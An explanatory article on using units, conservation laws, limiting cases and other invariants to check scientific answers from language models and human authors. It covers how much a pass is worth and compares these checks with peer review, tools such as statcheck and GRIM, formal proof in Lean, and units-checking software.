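# Checking AI scientific reasoning with units, conservation laws and other invariants

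## What is an invariant check, and what can a pass show?

An invariant check is an automatic test of a scientific answer that works even when no one knows the right answer. It checks for an invariant, a property that every correct answer to the problem must have, so an answer without it is wrong. For instance, a speed must have units of length per time, and the total energy of a closed system must stay constant. Scientists have long tested their own work this way. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 physicists at one university, who regarded several such tests as indispensable to their field. The same tests apply to the work of large language models, the AI systems that now derive results, carry out calculations and write simulation code for researchers.

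### Why test without a reference answer

Overseers of these models have more output to judge than they have time for. Amodei and colleagues named this problem scalable oversight in 2016. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives their definition as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models.

In science, the shortage is mostly of specialists. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited faculty and graduate researchers to audit six physics benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and matched problems to experts by subfield. They had suitable experts for only 56 of the 70 research-level challenges in one benchmark, CritPt. They also had no official solutions to CritPt, so the auditors derived the answers themselves. Checking is much faster when a solution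 is available. The annotator for *Physics-R1* (2026), who could see the reference solutions, sorted 100 faulty model answers by type of error in about three hours.

*Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes checking as the current bottleneck in AI-assisted research, because people can check AI results only to a very limited extent. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes rationing human attention. Automatic tests of consistency and format would be the lightest level of review, people would inspect random samples and flagged items, and only high-stakes claims would get a full human evaluation.

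Software testers met a version of this problem decades ago. The part of a test that decides whether a program's output is correct is called the test oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one is called the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that recognises leap years. Anyone can check the function's answer for 1900 by looking up that it was not a leap year, but a prediction of the next century's climate can't be checked this way.

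Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found several reasons why scientific programs are hard to test. Scientists often write a program because they don't know the answer. Some models have no single correct output for a given input. Even when an approximate answer exists, the tester has to choose how large a discrepancy to tolerate, and rounding errors or simplifications in the model can mask a fault. Kanewala and Bieman mention scientists who believed their physics needed revising and later found a small fault in the code.

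Reference answers also contain mistakes. Of the 308 error cases in their audit, Ansari and colleagues attributed 194 to defective questions or reference solutions, 95 to graders that had rejected correct answers, and only 19 to the model under test.

An invariant check works without a reference answer. Mughal and Bilal propose judging any test oracle by what one would cite to defend its verdict. The verdict of a conservation check can be defended by citing a law of physics, which is stronger support than the opinion of a second language model.

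### The properties that checks use

A dimension is the kind of quantity that a symbol stands for, such as length, time or mass. A unit, such as the metre or the foot, is a scale for measuring it. Both sides of an equation must have the same dimensions, and so must any terms added together.

Under a conservation law, some total, such as energy, momentum or electric charge, stays constant in a closed system. Where things can enter or leave, the corresponding balance rule is that the change inside a region equals what flows in, minus what flows out, plus what the region produces.

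A symmetry is a change to a problem that must leave the answer unchanged or alter it in a known way. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quantum particle with a definite energy, in a potential that is the same to the left and right of the origin. The particle's average position must be zero, so a calculation that yields any other value contains an error.

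A limiting case is a special setting of a problem where the answer is already known. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of an object on a slope at angle α, whose acceleration is g(sin α − μ cos α), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures friction. At 90° the slope is vertical and the object falls freely, so the formula must reduce to g, and it does. Substituting 27° doesn't test the formula, because nobody knows independently what the acceleration at that angle should be.

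A residual is the amount by which a proposed solution fails to satisfy an equation. An object of mass m falling through a fluid with drag coefficient k obeys m(dv/dt) = mg − kv. If we substitute v = gt, the solution for a vacuum, the two sides differ by kgt. This residual is zero at the moment of release and then grows, so whether the solution passes depends on the time of the check and the tolerance allowed. Residuals are especially useful for checking simulation code. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) points out, a program can run and return arrays of the right shape while its output is inconsistent with the underlying law. Testers can also use metamorphic relations, which link the outputs of two runs whose inputs differ in a known way.

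Software can apply many of these tests together. The system in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) translates a language model's written reasoning into code and tests it against 147 templates of physical laws.

### A ball on a ramp

Suppose a model has to find the speed v of a ball after it descends a height h of 1 metre from rest, with g = 9.8 m/s². The answer v = 2gh fails a unit check because 2gh has units of m²/s², while speed has units of m/s.

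The answer v = √(gh), or 3.13 m/s, has the right units, so the next test is an energy balance. A ball of mass m loses potential energy mgh as it falls, and at speed v it has kinetic energy ½mv². Setting these equal gives ½v² = gh. The proposed speed accounts for only half of the energy, so it fails the energy check. The answer v = √(2gh), or 4.43 m/s, accounts for all of it and passes both checks.

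It is the right answer for a ball that falls freely or slides without friction. For a solid sphere that rolls without slipping it is wrong. A worked solution from MIT explains where the energy goes: static friction with the ramp diverts some of the lost potential energy into rotation, without turning any of it into heat. A solid sphere of radius R has a moment of inertia (its resistance to being spun) of ⅖mR², and rolling fixes its rate of spin at v/R. The rotation therefore takes up ⅕mv². The complete balance is

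mgh = ½mv² + ⅕mv² = (7/10)mv²

and the speed is v = √(10gh/7), or 3.74 m/s. A solid ball rolling at 4.43 m/s would need 40% more energy than the descent supplies. The energy check accepted that speed only because it left out rotation.

| Answer | Speed at the bottom | Units | Energy balance without rotation | Energy balance with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2gh | none (wrong units) | fail | fail | fail |
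| √(gh) | 3.13 m/s | pass | fail (50% of the energy) | fail (70%) |
| √(2gh) | 4.43 m/s | pass | pass (100%) | fail (140%) |
| √(10gh/7), correct for a rolling solid sphere | 3.74 m/s | pass | fail (71%) | pass (100%) |

The incomplete check does damage in both directions. It accepts a wrong answer (a false pass) and rejects the right one (a false alarm).

Language models have made this mistake. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026) asked 17 configurations of OpenAI models, 40 times each, for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp 1 metre high. The models could choose 4.4 m/s, which ignores rotation, 3.7 m/s, which treats the ball as solid, or 3.4 m/s, which treats it as a rolling hollow sphere and is the expert's choice. GPT-4.1-nano chose 4.4 every time and GPT-4.1-mini in 87.5% of runs, while GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning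 effort always chose 3.4. An energy check that ignored rotation would have accepted every answer of 4.4 and rejected every answer of 3.4. A check written for a solid ball would also have rejected 3.4. Whoever writes the check therefore has to decide, as the model does, whether the ball rolls and whether it is solid or hollow.

### Necessary, not sufficient

Satisfying an invariant is necessary for an answer to be correct, but not sufficient, because some wrong answers satisfy it too. A failed check shows that the answer is wrong, provided that the check describes the problem properly. If the answer passes, we learn only that it satisfies the invariant, and it could still be wrong.

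Hofmann and colleagues make this point about dimensions, since a dimensional check cannot detect an error in a pure number such as 4π. In their example, a pendulum of length l takes a time 2π√(l/g) to swing back and forth, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A physicist can confirm that the formula does not contain the mass and that a longer pendulum swings more slowly, as it should. Any formula of the form a√(l/g) would pass the same tests, whatever the number a. Numerical checks have similar gaps. According to *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026), which describes a system for producing physics exercises, a solution can be numerically correct and have consistent units but still involve a car that accelerates at 20g. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI in economic theory, gives the general rule that a verifier's failure to break a claim shows only that the attempts it made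 did not refute the claim.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass can still be evidence. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct before any check, d the detection rate (the share of wrong answers that the check rejects) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). The chance that a passed answer is correct is then

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

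The numerator counts the correct answers that pass, and the denominator adds the wrong answers that also pass. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the check has d = 0.4 and f = 0. It passes all 700 correct answers, rejects 120 of the 300 wrong ones and passes the other 180. Of the 880 answers that pass, 700 are correct, so a pass raises confidence from 70% to about 80%. Raising it to 95% would require a detection rate of about 88%.

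*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and restates it in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is about 1.67 in the example. If wrong answers pass as often as correct ones, the multiplier is 1 and the check is useless.

How confident a pass should make us depends heavily on p, the probability that the answer was correct before the check. With the same check, a pass raises confidence to 94% when p = 0.9 but only to 42% when p = 0.3, so in the second case most of the answers that pass are still wrong. On the corrected benchmarks of Ansari and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averages between 79% and 95%, which leaves a weak check little to add on well-posed exercises. The same researchers also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and could not fully solve any of them. For problems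 like these p is presumably low, and a pass from a weak check should not convince anyone that the answer is correct.

Setting f to zero is a simplification, because invariant checks can reject correct answers, as the ball on the ramp shows. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a rule-based checker for mathematics rejected 10.4% of correct answers on one benchmark. That checker compares answers with a reference, so the figure does not carry over directly to invariant checks. With f = 0.1 in the example, the share of passing answers that are correct falls only slightly, from 80% to 78%. But 70 of the 190 answers the check rejects, more than a third, are now correct, whereas none were when f was zero.

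Several checks can do better than one if they miss different errors. If two checks each detect 40% of wrong answers independently, passing both would bring confidence to 87%. In practice, checks often catch the same errors. Any formula that satisfies the energy balance for the ball already has the right units, so a units check afterwards adds nothing. Repeating the same check doesn't help either, because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes, repeated verifier calls on the same candidate are not independent.

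The most misleading part of the formula is the single number d, because detection rates differ by type of error and are zero for some types. Suppose that the 120 wrong answers the check rejected all had errors in units, and the 180 it accepted all left out some physical effect. The average detection rate is 40%, but the check never catches an error of the second type. If a better model then stops making errors in units, the detection rate drops to zero, and a pass adds nothing to what the overseer already knew from the model's record. *Checking the Checkers* gives a real example of an error that goes undetected, in which an answer checker accepts results that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

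Simple checks are poorly suited to many of the errors that models make. In the *Physics-R1* sample of 100 wrong or partly wrong answers by Anthropic's Sonnet model to olympiad problems, 30 answered a neighbouring part of the question. An answer that gives the speed of the wrong block still has the right units and may be consistent with energy conservation. Another 22 used the wrong physical model or omitted a crucial effect, as in the rolling-ball example.

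Ansari and colleagues found comparable errors in a much stronger model. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly calculated three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, but reported the sum of their reciprocals instead of the sum of the factors. Both sums are pure numbers, so a units check would miss the error. In another problem, all four of its answers included the false claim that a certain material is superconducting. The claim fails when electrons cannot hop between sites, a case the question allowed. A units check would miss this error too, but checking that limiting case would have caught it every time.

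## Do mechanical checks find errors that human reviewers miss?

Mechanical checks find some kinds of error that human reviewers miss. Simple programs have found thousands of published statistics that contradict one another, in papers that reviewers and editors had approved. Reviewers also catch faults of design and modelling that nobody has written a check for. The implications for language models are less certain, because no published study seems to have given the same model outputs to human raters and to invariant checks and then counted what each missed. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from journals, benchmarks, exam marking and scientific software.

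### The closest study of model outputs

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) came nearest to a direct comparison. Three experts reviewed each of 300 answers to engineering problems from five language models and marked the flawed steps. A program then recomputed every calculation it could read, using the numbers in the answers, which requires no knowledge of the correct result. A separate language model, which had the reference steps, judged whatever the program had not flagged. In answers with a correct final result, the program and this model together found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had marked.

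The study used the experts' labels as the standard of truth, so an error that the experts overlooked could not count in the checks' favour. It therefore shows that people catch many errors that these checks miss, but it cannot show whether the checks catch errors that people miss.

Another part of Gull and colleagues' work provides limited evidence on this question. They ran the same recomputation on eleven other models and found a suspect calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of the answers with a correct final result, depending on the model. A domain expert judged 189 of these flags and confirmed 171 as real errors. A grader who checked only final results would have missed all 171.

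Recomputation misses a large class of errors, though, because a wrong explanation can accompany correct numbers. Gull and colleagues also tested 60 answers that had the right numbers but a deliberately planted misstatement of the rule behind them. The deterministic checks flagged none of them, and four language-model judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

Other researchers compare mechanical checks with language-model judges. *World Models in Words* (2026), for example, describes unit and physics checks on the written reasoning of models that interpret images, with such judges as a baseline. This comparison costs less than hiring experts, but it doesn't show which errors human reviewers would have missed.

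### How much people miss

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a study that enrolled 607 *BMJ* reviewers and used three test papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference to their ability to detect errors.

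Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, got similar results with a fictitious migraine drug trial containing ten major errors. Of the 203 people who reviewed it, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The 15 who recommended acceptance had identified 17% of the major errors, and the 117 who recommended rejection had identified only 39%.

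These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. They are also limited evidence about mechanical checks, because many of the planted errors, such as a biased randomisation procedure or a conclusion that went beyond the data, can't be found by checking units or recomputing sums either.

A language model can find some errors that reviewers miss. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, or more than four per paper. They considered 86 of these substantive. The checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted on purpose, so the papers probably contained more mistakes than it flagged. It relies on a language model's judgment and does not test invariants, but its results show how many errors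 survive in published work.

People also miss errors when the author is a language model. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to assess GPT-4's long answers to medical exam questions, most of them chosen because the model had got them wrong. The clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. On the 222 questions with a reliable answer key, a single clinician rejected 44% of the 160 flawed answers and 8% of the 62 correct ones. A clinician's approval therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.65. Passing a check that catches 40% of errors and raises no false alarms would increase the odds by about the same factor.

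Those medical questions were unusually hard, and the results may not apply to physics. The programmers in the same study did far better, rejecting about 98% of 317 faulty solutions to competition problems. Recchia and colleagues required them to support any verdict of "incorrect" with a test case on which the program failed. The programs may have been easier to judge than the medical answers, but this requirement probably helped too, because it made each programmer build a small mechanical check.

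The programmers were worse at finding faults in explanations than in programs. When an explanation reached the right verdict on the code for the wrong reasons, an annotator's account of what was wrong matched the reference account in only 26% of 314 cases. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of these cases were ambiguous, but they also found that annotators often overlooked subtle errors in an argument whose conclusion was correct. This is a concern for anyone who relies on people to review a model's derivations, where a correct final answer can hide a bad step.

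### Errors in the answer keys

Experts who write benchmark questions make mistakes too. Ansari and colleagues found defective questions and solutions in physics benchmarks, and similar problems have been reported in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions by specialists in many fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only questions in those two subjects. The exam's own team later put the figure at about 18%. FutureHouse partly blamed the review procedure, which did not require reviewers to verify a question's rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

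More careful vetting helps. Several experts had already reviewed the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. When Recchia and colleagues had a new group of experts work through the questions, they set aside only seven because of disagreements with the original question writers.

Experts can do much better than journal reviewers at finding planted errors. *EngTrace*, by Gull and colleagues, uses 150 templates, short programs that generate engineering problems with worked solutions. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed the templates, along with four deliberately defective ones per branch. Every expert rejected all four defective templates, for a total of 60 rejections out of 60. The experts had to solve an example of each problem by hand before seeing the worked solution, which is more than journals ask of their reviewers.

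These experts also found problems that the automated screening had missed. Programs had checked 500 random versions of each template and confirmed that every printed calculation followed from its printed numbers. A panel of language models had then passed 147 of the 150 templates. In the first round of human review, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those 147.

### Disagreement between markers

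When two people mark the same answer differently, at least one has probably misjudged it, unless the marking criteria are vague. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave three markers the reference answers and 1,151 GPT-3.5 answers to school and textbook physics questions. All three markers gave the same mark to 883 answers (76.7%). They gave three different marks to 32 answers, although most questions were worth only one or two marks.

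Human marking was much less reliable for essays. Five experienced markers graded short physics essays out of 100, and two markers typically differed by about 7 marks. The average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so they barely agreed on which essays were better. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a program could match the human marks closely on average without being able to tell a good essay from a bad one.

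A mechanical check gives the same result every time and isn't affected by fatigue. People who mark in bulk take shortcuts. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, collected three model solutions to each question in their largest data set. They marked the first in full and scanned the other two for key steps and results, going back to mark all three only if they noticed a deviation. This shortcut is sensible, but it can miss an error between the key steps.

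Agreement rates don't show whether people or software are right when they differ. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), physics experts agreed with an automated grader on 81.8% of 192 judgments about research by AI agents. The remaining 35 or so could be errors by the grader, the experts or a mix of the two. Statistical checks on published papers are more informative, because a person can usually settle a dispute over a reported error by going back to the data.

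### What simple arithmetic finds in published papers

Psychologists report many results in a fixed format, such as t(28) = 1.90, p < .05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. It can be calculated from the test statistic t (here 1.90) and the degrees of freedom (28), which depend on the sample size. For a two-sided test, these numbers give a p-value of about 0.068, so the reported result is inconsistent. A program called statcheck extracts such results from papers and recalculates the p-values.

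Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used statcheck to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers with usable results contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and one in eight contained a mismatch that changed whether a result was significant. All of these papers had passed peer review. Any reviewer could have redone the calculations, but presumably few tried.

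Some of the flags are false alarms. If the example used a one-sided test, the correct p-value would be half as large, about 0.034, and the reported result would be accurate. Statcheck looks for wording that indicates a one-sided test, but authors don't always say they used one. Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist, objected in 2016 that the program also flags p-values that researchers have properly adjusted, for example because they ran many tests at once.

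Nuijten and colleagues replied in 2017 with a comparison against results that people had checked by hand. Statcheck detected 85.3% to 100% of the inconsistencies and correctly passed 96.0% to 100% of the consistent results, depending on its settings and the treatment of adjusted p-values. Even so, a small false-alarm rate can make many of the flags false when most results are consistent. If 10% of p-values are inconsistent and the program performs at the bottom of both ranges, about three flags in ten are false.

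This became a practical problem in 2016, when Chris Hartgerink, one of statcheck's users, posted automatic reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The German Psychological Society complained that mistaken flags could damage authors' reputations. Someone needs to recheck each flagged result, and nobody was going to do that for so many reports.

The best evidence that statcheck adds something to human review comes from journals that adopted it. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) covers more than 7,000 articles from two journals that added the program to their review process and two similar journals that did not. All four journals used human reviewers throughout, and inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the two that also used statcheck.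 This is the closest the literature comes to comparing review with and without a mechanical check, but the journals chose for themselves whether to adopt statcheck, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

The GRIM test is even simpler and needs only a mean and a sample size. Suppose a paper reports that 25 people rated something in whole numbers, with a mean of 3.43. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 85 gives a mean of 3.40 and a total of 86 gives 3.44, so no set of 25 ratings has a mean of 3.43.

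One can calculate the test's detection rate in advance. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with random wrong decimals fails about 75% of the time. With 80 people it fails about 20% of the time, and with 100 or more the test is useless for means reported to two decimals. The test can also raise false alarms. If two of the 25 people skipped the question and the paper didn't mention it, a mean of 3.43 fails the test even though it is correct, because 79/23 rounds to 3.43.

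In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and found 71 to which the test applied. About half of these (36) contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained more than one. They requested the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine data sets. They confirmed at least one reporting error in all nine cases, and two of the articles needed extensive corrections. This is encouraging, although researchers who declined to share their data may have had different problems from those who agreed.

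### An error that lasted twenty years

Physics has fewer examples, perhaps because its papers seldom report results in a format that lets a program recompute them. Finding the error in the most striking recent case required much more than an invariant check.

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of fields that gives other particles their mass, and a popular extension has two. The potential energy of these fields must be bounded from below, or it could fall without limit. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem establishing when this condition holds, and their paper became a standard reference.

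Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to translate the 2006 results into Lean, a proof assistant. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean as code, and the software accepts a proof only if every step follows. Tooby-Smith chose the 2006 paper because it looked easy to formalise and unlikely to contain a mistake, but its main theorem turned out to be false.

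The error is easy to follow. One can write the potential as

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

where K ≥ 0 measures the overall size of the fields, and the vector k, of length at most 1, gives the direction in which they grow. The 2006 argument considers one direction at a time. It requires either that J₄ is positive, in which case the K² term wins in the end, or that J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. In both cases V has a lowest value along that direction. It doesn't follow that V has a lowest value overall, because the minimum can get deeper without limit as the direction changes. When J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the minimum is −J₂²/(4J₄), and this becomes enormous if J₄ shrinks faster than J₂².

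The potential in Tooby-Smith's counterexample, with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², satisfies the 2006 condition in every direction but has no lower bound. In the direction k₁ = cos θ, k₂ = −sin θ, the minimum of V is about −100 at θ = 0.1 and about −10,000 at θ = 0.01. At θ = 0, both terms vanish and V is zero.

Simple invariant checks would not have caught the error. The units are correct, and the energy stays bounded when the fields grow in any fixed direction, which is the obvious limiting case to check. A test of that kind misled everyone. The formal proof failed because Lean requires an argument that covers all directions at once. A complete formal proof is much stronger than a passed invariant check because it shows that the result follows from its definitions.

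The *European Physical Journal C*, which published the 2006 paper, received a *Correction* (2026) to it on 16 April 2026 and published the correction on 6 July. The practical damage is probably small because, as Tooby-Smith notes, the error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler criterion that remains valid. To Tooby-Smith's knowledge, this is the first non-trivial error anyone has found by formalising a physics paper. The paper was also one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalise, so Tooby-Smith worries that there are many more errors. That may be so, but we can't estimate the error rate from one paper.

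Lean guarantees that the proof is correct, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the physicist intended. *ReForm* (2025) examined two benchmarks of mathematical problems that human specialists had translated into formal language, and found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. Tooby-Smith wrote and checked the formal statements by hand, without extensive use of AI, partly to guard against such errors.

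### What people catch and checks do not

In *Refinement type contracts for verification of scientific investigative software* (2019), Maxwell Shinn used several methods to find bugs in one program and recorded which method found each bug. The program, PyDDM, simulates how people and animals decide between two options by accumulating noisy evidence until they are confident enough to choose. Shinn added contracts to it, which are conditions that the computer tests whenever a function runs. Many of them are invariants, such as the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. Shinn also wrote conventional tests and had people review the code.

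| Method | Bug that it found | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A typo in an equation made a positive quantity negative | Slight |
| Contracts | After an upgrade, a list no longer began with zero, as later code assumed | Slight |
| Contracts | Model fits exploited the coarse time steps, and the probabilities no longer added up to 1 | Slight |
| Contracts | Numerical instability produced probabilities just below zero | Would probably have come to light eventually |
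| Unit tests | A new way of storing probabilities changed the behaviour of a distant part of the code | None |
| Code review | Some rare cases used the previous time step instead of the next one | None |
| Code review | The program chose a poor algorithm for a few models | None |

Neither the contracts nor the tests caught the two bugs that the reviewers found, probably because code with these bugs can still produce valid output. A simulation that takes its values from the wrong time step can produce positive probabilities that add up to 1, and an inefficient algorithm can produce correct ones, so someone has to know what the code is for to notice either problem.

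The table's four-to-two count in favor of contracts is not a fair comparison. Shinn wrote both the contracts library and much of PyDDM, and used the contracts throughout development, so reviewers may never have had the chance to find the bugs that the contracts caught first. Three further bugs are perhaps better evidence of the contracts' value. They were in code that PyDDM users had written without contracts, and all three would have affected results. The contracts inside PyDDM caught them when the users' code passed it faulty values.

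Shinn also describes an error in brain-scan analysis. The researchers converted correlations, which lie between −1 and 1, with a function called the Fisher transform, then accidentally applied it again. The first transform pushed only correlations above about 0.76 in size outside that range, and for these the second returned "not a number". The next step ignored them without warning, so the final graph looked normal. The team lost several weeks of work. A contract with a one-line condition on the range of the inputs would have stopped the program at once.

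Language models make the kind of errors that only Shinn's reviewers caught. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) describes a molecular simulation script by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 that passed every automated stage but failed human inspection on physical grounds. The automated stages covered the script's structure and a short trial run, so more demanding checks might have caught the problem. But an expert would still have had to choose checks that suited the simulation.

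*MedPhysBench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many errors mechanical checks can't catch. Researchers planted 150 errors in medical physics calculations, where mistakes can lead to the wrong dose of radiation. A program that only recomputed the arithmetic would detect 34 of them, or 23%. A units check could also catch the 14 unit errors and any wrong formulas with the wrong dimensions. But 44 of the errors were missing factors, and many such factors are pure numbers, so leaving them out doesn't change the units. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 44 by working through the full calculations. For errors like these, a strong language model may be a better reviewer than a simple program.

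Errors that models make on their own can be even harder to catch with mechanical checks. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 67% of a model's failed solutions to word problems contained no false equation. In one of them, the model needlessly multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 that someone had eaten at breakfast, then did the rest of the calculation correctly. An arithmetic check can't catch this mistake, which a person who reads the question will spot immediately.

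Combining several checks catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) inserted errors into materials data that software had gathered from published papers. Checking whether each value was physically plausible raised no false alarms but caught only 38% of the unit errors, because the rest still produced plausible numbers. Adding comparisons between papers and a statistical model caught 81% of errors of all kinds, but about 15% of the flags were false, and someone has to sort those out.

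Crystallographers have combined automated checks with human review for longer than most researchers. They submit the arrangement of atoms in a crystal as a standard file, and a service called checkCIF tests the file for problems such as overlooked symmetry or implausible distances between atoms. Authors must fix or explain the serious alerts, and human editors and reviewers then assess the paper.

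In 2010 the editors of *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, Harrison, Simpson and Weil, reported in an editorial that at least 70 structures in their journal were fabricated. The fabricators had taken genuine measurements from one crystal and replaced one or more atoms in the model to create apparently new compounds. Because the measurements were real and most of the structure was right, the files were plausible enough to pass both the reviewers and the version of the checkCIF program then in use. The fraud was discovered during work on better validation tests. One sign was that supposedly different compounds shared the same underlying data. Neither a reviewer with a single manuscript nor a program that tested one file at a time could have detected this.

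## What does a units check catch?

A units check catches formulas that combine the wrong kinds of quantity, such as a length added to a time, and calculations that mix scales, such as metres with centimetres. It misses any error that leaves the units unchanged, which probably includes most errors by current language models. Running the check takes almost no work, but finding out what unit each number has takes much more.

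### How the arithmetic works

Software records the dimension of a quantity as a list of exponents, one for each base quantity. The International System of Units has seven base quantities (length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity), so McKeever (2022), who sets out the rules, uses lists of seven exponents. Mechanics needs only mass, length and time. In that order, a speed has the dimension (0, 1, −1), because it is a length divided by a time, and a pure number has the dimension (0, 0, 0).

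When the program multiplies two quantities, it adds their lists, and when it divides them, it subtracts one list from the other. It allows quantities to be added, subtracted or equated only if their lists are identical.

The upward force on an object in a fluid is F = ρgV, where ρ is the fluid's density and V is the volume of fluid the object displaces.

| Quantity | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
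| Density ρ (kg/m³) | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Acceleration g (m/s²) | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Volume V (m³) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Product ρgV | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The dimensions of each side of F = ρgV can be written as exponents of mass, length and time. A force is a mass times an acceleration, so the left side is (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −2) = (1, 1, −2). The right side matches because ρV is a mass and g is an acceleration. If a model left out g, the right side would be (1, 0, 0), a mass, and the check would fail. If the model wrote 2ρgV, the check would pass despite the error, because the 2 has no units.

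### Dimensions and scales

Milligrams and micrograms both measure mass, so they have the same dimensional exponents, but they differ by a factor of 1,000. A dimension check compares only the exponents, so it accepts a dose in milligrams where the formula needs micrograms. A unit check also compares the scales, so it rejects the dose.

*SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a bug of this kind in ArduPilot, an open-source program that flies drones. To predict the vertical distance to an obstacle, the code subtracted the closing speed times the elapsed time, in metres, from the current distance, in centimetres. If the obstacle is 10 metres (1,000 centimetres) away and the gap closes at 5 metres per second, the distance after two seconds is zero, but the code would calculate 1,000 − 10 = 990 centimetres.

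An earlier tool called Phys can't detect this bug, because both numbers are lengths. Taylor and colleagues' program stores a power of ten next to the exponents, 0 for a metre and −2 for a centimetre, and reports the mismatch. It found 14 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and a similar program, PX4. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a confusion between imperial and metric units, which would also have passed a dimension check.

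Some checks do even less, such as an optional training reward in *Physics-R1* that only tests whether software recognises the names of the units.

### Finding out the units

Most programming languages store numbers without units. Programmers can declare the units, software can infer them from the surrounding code, or a language model can extract them from a text.

Declaring every unit is a lot of work. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues, 2020) reports that scientific Fortran code has about one variable for every ten lines. At that rate, the Met Office's weather and climate model, which has more than a million lines, would need about 100,000 declarations.

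Inference reduces the number of units that programmers have to declare. If a program contains v = d/t, and we declare d in metres and t in seconds, then v must be in metres per second. In a collection of small Fortran programs, this kind of inference saved about 80% of the declarations. If the Met Office model allowed the same saving, it would still need about 20,000 declarations.

Inferred units can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, the line v = d/t is consistent with d in miles and t in hours, even if the programmer meant other units. The tool in *Precise inference of expressive units of measurement types* (Xiang, Luo and Dietl, 2020) therefore has a mode that writes the inferred units into the program for people to inspect.

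Some tools use further clues to infer a variable's units. Phys, for example, treats a variable whose name ends in "position" as being in metres, but drone software often doesn't follow this convention. Taylor and colleagues instead ran the drone software in a simulator that tracks quantities with known units. If a variable always ends up close to the simulated altitude in metres, it is probably an altitude in metres too.

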